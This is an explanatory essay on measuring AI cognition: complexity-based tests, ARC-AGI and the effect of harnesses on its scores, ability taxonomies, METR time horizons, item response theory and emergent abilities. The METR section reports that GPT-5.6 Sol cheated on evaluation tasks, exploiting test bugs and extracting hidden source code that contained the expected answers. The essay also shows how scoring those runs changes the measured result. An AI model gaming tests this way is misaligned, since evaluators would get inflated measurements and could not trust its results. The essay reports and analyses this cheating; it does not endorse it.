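Researchers could still agree to measure complexity with one simple machine, as they once agreed on the length of a metre. A forecaster who used that machine would have to check that the same AI systems rank in the same order with other simple machines.

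### Puzzles graded by complexity

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, which applies similar mathematics to puzzles that people can answer. Each question is a sequence of letters to continue, such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. According to *Artificiality's First Exam*, programs in a very small programming language generate the sequences, and a search for the shortest program determines each one's difficulty. At low difficulty, every short program that fits the given letters must continue them in the same way, which rules out far-fetched alternatives like the formula that gave 58.

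The C-test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p) : U(p) = x}

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p and T(p) is the number of steps p takes to output x on the machine U. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has a value of 30. Unlike K, this quantity is computable, because a search can abandon any program that has run for too long. Levin also devised a search method that would find such a program after roughly 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, and the number of steps doubles each time the value rises by 1.

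*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes preliminary experiments in which people did worse on sequences with higher calculated difficulty. Their results also correlated with their IQ test scores. Unlike most measures of complexity, calculated difficulty therefore predicts something else, in this case human performance, and the test's designers could compute it before anyone took the test. The useful range seems narrow, though, because people rarely succeeded at difficulty 8 or above.

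*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. It also mentions the criticism that the test is static. Its letters do not respond to the person taking it, who has nothing to explore and no need to plan a series of actions. A computer could also do well by running Levin's search very fast, without being able to do anything else.

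Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, had already shown this problem with ordinary IQ tests. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, the program had only about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests. Eight years after the 2003 paper, the psychologist Douglas Detterman doubted that anyone would soon take up the challenge of building a machine to pass IQ tests.

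An IQ test is informative about people because those who do well on it also tend to be good at many other things. Psychologists established this by testing people, so it may not hold for a machine. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other kinds of mathematics, but a pocket calculator is not. Similarly, a score of 100 describes where a person stands among other people, but for Sanghi and Dowe's program it describes only how well the program answers the test's questions.

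Modern AI systems are far more versatile than that program, but Chen points out that training data could also distort their scores. If one system's training data included material related to an IQ test and another's did not, the first might score higher even if it were worse at everything else. IQ test questions could still be useful for testing AI systems, but researchers would need to show that scores predict other abilities in those systems too.

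### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it receives. He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill by programming in enough knowledge or providing enough practice.

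For a single task on which a system reaches a required level of skill, the core of his formula is

intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution a system has to work out beyond what the training examples show. If the shortest program for the whole task has 1,000 bits, and 600 of them are still missing once the shortest program for the training examples is known, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. A system's score is this difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and the experience it needs. A system with prior knowledge of 0.1 that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. One with the same prior knowledge that needs experience of 1.1 scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, even though both end up equally skilled. The full formula averages such values over many tasks and ways of training.

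This definition explains why a person who learns a game in an afternoon seems more intelligent than a program that needs millions of practice games to play equally well. But it still relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate a system's intelligence exactly, and the result depends on the choice of reference machine.

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to apply the idea without calculating the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles use only basic knowledge that Chollet expected all test-takers to share, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object. Since each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, memorised answers should be of little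 use.

*Artificiality's First Exam* objects that the mathematics plays "no operative role" in the test. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, and the difficulty levels come from human performance rather than a calculation. The objection is accurate, so an ARC-AGI score does not measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. A language model may learn a puzzle's rule from three examples, but it has already trained on an enormous amount of text. His formula would include the relevant part of that training in the denominator, but the score does not account for it.

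Scores also depend on how much computing a system uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost per puzzle reflects how efficiently a system solves puzzles, but not how efficiently it learned to solve them.

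### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. It followed this in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the actions do, work out the aim and achieve it. The player's actions change what happens next, which answers the criticism that the C-test is static.

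According to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), people can solve all of the games in *ARC-AGI-3*. A system's score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean it solved 60% of the games. The table shows the best results for leading AI models since the benchmark's release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at release | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% |
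| March release, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation reported the July result in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and both September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The Standard harness does not depend on which company made the model, and the foundation uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the information a model can take into account at one time. In a long game, these features can affect which earlier moves and discoveries the model can still use.

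*GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that the model saturates the test. The foundation does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, September 2026) stresses that the two scores do not show progress over time, since they are from the same day.

The model was the same in both cases, so the gap of 37.2 percentage points comes from the change of harness. The 62.7% score still measures the model and its harness together, because the model needs some software to play at all and a third harness might produce a different score. Researchers can compare two models by using the same harness for both, but they cannot measure a model's ability at these games without a harness.

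It is less clear whether the better harness should count. Chen argues that a person controlling a robot with superhuman strength and speed would be no more intelligent, even though they could solve many more problems. By the same reasoning, a helpful harness should not count towards a model's intelligence. But memory, unlike strength, is part of cognition. People use their own memory to keep track of a long game, so a harness that helps a model remember may make the comparison with people fairer. That argument would not apply to a harness designed around one particular test, because its developers would be supplying some of the solution.

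Forecasters should look at the best combination of model and software to see what AI systems can do, but it is better to keep the software the same when measuring how quickly models are improving. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months is very fast by either standard. But a trend line from Claude Opus 5's 30.16% to Astra's 99.9% would credit the newer model with some of the gain that came from its software.

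### Cognitive work and cognitive gain

Fulbright tries to measure thinking by what it does to information, rather than by which problems it solves. He builds on Ronaldo Vigo's theory of how people learn categories. In that theory, the structural complexity of a category F represents how hard it is to learn:

ψ(F) = |F| e^(−kΦ²)

|F| is the number of items in the category and k is a constant that depends on how many features the items have. Φ is higher if items tend to stay in the category when one of their features changes. Take eight objects that are black or white, round or square, and large or small. The category "black" contains four of them, and changing the shape or size of a black object never removes it from the category. With Vigo's way of calculating Φ, this category has a structural complexity of about 1.05. A category of four objects chosen so that any single change removes an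 object has a structural complexity of 4, and people do find such categories much harder to learn.

Fulbright then defines two quantities for a process that turns one body of information into another:

cognitive gain: G = (ψ_out − ψ_in) / ψ_in

cognitive work: W = |ψ_out − ψ_in| + ψ_lost

The subscripts refer to the input and output information. The term ψ_lost covers intermediate results that the process creates and then discards. If a process reduces structural complexity from 4 to 1 and discards intermediate results with a complexity of 2, its cognitive gain is −0.75 and its cognitive work is 5. The gain is negative because the information has become easier to learn, which is confusing if the purpose of the work was to make it easier to learn.

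When people and machines work together, Fulbright divides the machines' cognitive work by the people's. A ratio above 1 means the machines are doing more of the work. This gives forecasters a clear threshold, but crossing it doesn't show human-level performance. A machine that produced and threw away many useless intermediate results would raise the ratio without achieving anything.

Fulbright considers entropy and Kolmogorov complexity unsuitable for measuring cognition because both tend to fall when someone sorts a list, even though sorting makes the list more useful. Finding a name in a list of a million takes at most about 20 comparisons if the list is alphabetical, but about 500,000 on average if it is unsorted. Reversing the sign of the measure would not help, because many kinds of thinking do something other than put information in order.

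Fulbright also criticizes the theory behind his own measures. A set of pizza toppings and a set of observations that identify a patient's cancer could have the same structural complexity, but the second is far more important. None of the measures he reviews can distinguish easy thinking, such as remembering a fact, from hard thinking, such as creating something new. He once expected to find a single measure of cognition but now thinks it will take a family of them. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet used his measures to make a testable prediction.

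## How well do current tests compare AI cognition with human cognition?

Most researchers who test AI systems don't use a theory of complexity. Some test these systems on a list of human abilities. Others time people on a task and then check whether an AI system can do it, and still others fit a statistical scale to the results of many tests. Forecasters can plot the numbers from all these methods, but the methods compare AI systems with one another more reliably than with people, because researchers often have to estimate the human results or do without them.

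### Lists of human abilities

For more than a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember lists well, both tasks probably draw on the same ability. This work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and each of those into narrower ones.

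*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is divided into induction (4%), deduction (2%), working out what other people believe (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%). One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out the rule for sorting cards when they are told only whether each choice was right.

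| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

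GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, such as the plot of a story a user told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can hide such a weakness, for instance by giving a model a very large working memory and feeding it all the earlier conversations each time. This is expensive, and they argue that it fails for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

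The total depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage were left out, GPT-5 would score 63% on the remaining nine abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If a system's score were that of its weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 and the table would show no progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

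The threshold is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every area of the test. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates could not answer both. Evaluators mark the tasks by hand, so two evaluators could give the same system different totals. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are too few to show a trend and do not include the stronger models of 2026.

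Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticize existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The earlier list by Hendrycks and colleagues includes speed as an ability but has no separate entries for attention or metacognition. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Both lists include memory, reasoning and perception, so they agree more than the taxonomies of complexity do.

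Burnell and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. Researchers first test an AI system on many private tasks for each cognitive faculty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. Nobody has published results from the full procedure. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and existing benchmarks have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

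This procedure would supply the human measurement that most tests lack, but percentiles are a poor scale for measuring progress. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve and a system starts at the average. Improving by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary, would take it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Two more improvements of the same size would take it only to about the 98th and then the 99.9th. A forecaster plotting percentiles would see progress slow even though the system had improved by the same amount each time.

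Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is a higher threshold than average human ability, because few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

### Do human categories fit machines?

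Psychologists group abilities by how test scores vary among people, but scores may vary differently among machines. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for a test that includes guessing the missing letter in "do_r". A person who failed that question would probably write badly too. GPT-4 failed partly because language models receive text in chunks, often of several letters, that don't directly show the spelling.

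*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) leaves open whether a test item adapted from psychology measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Burnell and colleagues also doubt that human and machine cognition will match exactly, because some AI systems have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with lasers, and some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines.

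One approach is to measure what a system achieves and ignore how it does so. This works well for finding gaps. If human-level AI has to match people on every ability tested, a system that scores zero on long-term memory doesn't qualify, whether or not "long-term memory" is a natural category for machines. The approach is less useful for predicting performance on tasks outside the test, because that requires knowing which abilities occur together in machines.

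Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test would still measure searching.

### Human working time

A second method measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it, so it does not require choosing a list of abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates.

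METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as 6 hours long, because 4 × 9 = 6 × 6. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the system's probability of success at each task length. The system's time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50% or 80%.

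The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the probability of success is 1/2), and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20.

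Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

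For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that k is about 0.6. Its predicted success rate is therefore about 81% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only 6% longer. The intervals are too wide to conclude much from one pair of models, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run. Still, the 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

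Later models have longer horizons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR updated its tasks and estimates in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

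Estimates of how fast horizons grow depend on the tasks and the period. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The last figure in the table is the one Faisal gives for the November update.

| Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 | 196 days |
| Original | 2023 | 165 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days |
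| Original | 2024 | 109 days |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | not stated | about 3.6 months |

Changing the tasks changed the distances between models more than their order. METR lists seven models with estimates from both the original and the January task collections, and both collections rank them in the same order. But GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of one version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and 59 times on the new ones. The mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed in the same way, though much less. After METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

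### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to design and time. In the January collection, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. According to The Decoder, only five tasks in the collection take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

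A test also stops being informative when a system passes nearly everything. Without failures on long tasks, the data do not show where the fitted curve crosses 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January collection as nearly saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports the same problem with another set of tasks, which measures how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. The evaluators had to add ten invented benchmarks to get even a rough estimate.

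With so few long tasks, how a few attempts are marked can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The table shows three ways of marking the cheating runs.

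| How METR marks cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. To see how the figures can differ so much, suppose a model attempts five long tasks, solves one, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the three tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

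Counting a cheat as a success gives the model credit for an ability the task was not meant to test. Counting it as a failure is safer but may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving the run out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

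Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier collections, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These longer tasks raise the upper limit of what the tests can measure, but the human times for them are again estimates.

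### What does human working time miss?

The time people take to complete a task has clear advantages as a measure of its difficulty. Time is easy to understand, and it has equal units and a true zero. A time horizon also has meaning outside the test, since employers plan and pay for work by the hour. But equal units of time are not necessarily equal units of ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a larger or smaller improvement in ability than going from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks.

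Human time also only partly predicts how difficult a task is for a machine. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time. If human time fully captured difficulty for a machine, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half of the time on each task. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

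METR chooses tasks that nobody can easily split into separate pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

The human times depend on who does the work. METR's professionals average about five years' experience, but they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the software might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

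The method also leaves out people who fail. If only half of the professionals finish a six-hour task, an AI system that succeeds half of the time has matched them, but its score makes it look half as reliable as they are. For a fair comparison, METR would have to report human success rates under the same conditions. Even then, there would be no obvious threshold for human-level AI, because people can work on one project for years.

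The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, come with precise instructions and have answers a computer can check. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when an evaluator judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

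Newsroom America reports two tests of judgement from the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows that models will remain unable to do such tasks, but progress on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of when models will master them. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

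In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI, and finds that models complete far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. This gap is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a measure of useful work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The growth rates are harder to compare, however, because employees may give better models vaguer and more difficult tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

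### Scales fitted to test results

METR fixes the difficulty of a task in advance from human working time. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead estimates difficulty and ability together from the results. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 1/2. A longer version adds a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses, such as 25% on a question with four options.

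The method can compare test-takers who have never taken the same test. Suppose that a = 1 and that the questions within each test are equally difficult. Model A takes only test 1, model C takes only test 2, and model B takes both.

| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken (prediction: 12%) | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | not taken (prediction: 88%) | 50% | 2 |

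Setting test 1's difficulty to 0 gives the scale a starting point. A scores 50% on test 1, so A's ability is also 0. B scores 73%, which corresponds to an ability 1 unit above the test's difficulty. B scores 27% on test 2, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above B's ability, at 2. C scores 50% on test 2, so C's ability is also 2. A and C have the same raw score, but C's ability is 2 units higher. The formula also predicts how A would score on test 2 and C on test 1, and researchers can check these predictions by running the models on those tests.

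The starting point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. The distances between abilities are meaningful only if the formula describes the results well. The formula fails, for example, if A is better at mathematics and C is better at writing, because a single ability score cannot represent both. Burnell and colleagues suggest using item response theory to score each faculty on their list separately, which would reduce that problem.

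The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each AI model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. Epoch chose to set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This choice is a convention, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Forecasters can use the index to follow progress for longer than any single benchmark allows. When models reach the top of one benchmark, a harder one can replace it, provided that some models have been tested on both.

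The index can predict a model's score on a benchmark the model has not taken, but only if other models have taken it, because otherwise the index has no estimate of the benchmark's difficulty. It is also limited to existing benchmarks, which mostly contain questions with checkable answers. Naam criticises forecasters who use the index to extend METR's chart, because the result still overestimates what models do in real research.

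Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up can depend on the units used. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark index Anthropic uses, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio compares gains at different levels of the scale. If a unit near the top is easier to gain than one lower down, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

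### Rating the questions first

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues developed a way to predict how AI models will perform on unfamiliar tasks. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model then used the rubrics to rate more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, giving each demand a level from 0 upwards. A tested model's ability to meet each demand is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to half.

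A physics question might need level 4 reasoning but only level 1 knowledge. A model with level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning would probably fail it. A single measure of overall ability would hide this, because the model's strong knowledge would offset its weak reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. This is stronger evidence of validity than a high correlation between two similar benchmarks, because the ratings predict results that played no part in creating them. Measures of complexity have rarely passed such a test.

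The scales also stay fixed when a new AI model appears, whereas a fitted index may shift. But the ratings come from a language model, which could misjudge questions that are difficult for it. Predicting success on existing kinds of question is also easier than predicting success on a month of research. Researchers would still need to place people on the scales to use them in a forecast of human-level AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* attempts this by extrapolating from the people who took each test.

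### Do the scores measure ability or size?

Even a scale that predicts well may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a language model's results drastically. Averaging many benchmarks should reduce such errors, but the average could still reflect something other than mathematical ability.

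Kearns compares two existing ways of finding the abilities behind a set of scores. Psychologists use latent factor models, which use a few hidden abilities to explain why some scores rise together, and allow for error in each score. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress many benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those to predict performance on other tasks. Kearns finds that the main "ability" found by both methods is largely a stand-in for the AI model's size, or number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

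The same thing would happen if psychologists tested a mixed group of 6-year-olds and 16-year-olds. The older children would do better at almost everything, so the statistics would show one dominant ability that mostly reflected age. The psychologists would have to control for age to find out whether vocabulary and arithmetic are separate abilities.

Kearns does this for language models with what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, apart from some measurement error. He fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of language model scores, using the separate tasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.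 It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

These results suggest that language models have distinguishable abilities and that a single overall score can conceal them. They also make it riskier to assume that those abilities are structured like human intelligence, since people do not differ in size the way language models do. A strong general factor in a test of language models may show only that the sample included large and small models, whereas in a test of adults it is evidence that their abilities are related.

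Kearns's method would be difficult to apply to the most capable systems, because it needs parameter counts that most of their developers keep secret. His data also contain no human results. Researchers could use the method to check whether a benchmark measures reasoning in language models, but they would need separate evidence that the benchmark measures the same ability in people.

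## Do new abilities appear unpredictably as AI models grow?

Language models improve on most tests as their developers make them larger. On some tests, however, small models all do about as well as guessing, and then a much larger one does well. Researchers call such an ability emergent. Krakauer and colleagues use the word more strictly, and also look for a change in the model's internal organisation. If such jumps are common, forecasters who extend a trend in test scores may miss important abilities. They therefore want to know whether the jumps are real, and whether anyone can predict their size, their timing and the abilities involved.

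### Sudden jumps in test scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a chunk of text such as a short word or a few digits. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If it gave a probability of 1/4 to the token that came next, its loss on that token is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) notes that the average loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together. But success at a particular task can rise abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered less than 1% of three-digit additions correctly. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

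Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than the average for a season.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and they argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion, so the size at which an ability appears differs between model families.

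Scores that stay flat as models grow can also be misleading. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

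### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a five-token answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. A steady rise in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

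| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy per token can therefore improve steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

GPT-3's addition results fit this explanation fairly well. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. That is a large improvement, but the model also grew 29-fold, and the ability no longer seems to appear suddenly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the additions by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer. Performance then improved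 smoothly, and they could derive the jump in fully correct answers from the smooth curve.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that loss was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought such scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tests where the model only has to choose one option.

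The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. CSET notes that a model that can almost perform a task is not much more useful than one that cannot perform it at all. An accountant has no use for a total with four of its five digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and his colleagues claimed only that other scores make the same progress more predictable, and did not object to using all-or-nothing ones.

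Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. The sum of 499 and 501 is 1,000. If a test gives credit for each correct digit, the answer 2,000 scores higher than 999 because it has three correct digits and 999 has none, even though 2,000 is off by 1,000 and 999 is off by only 1.

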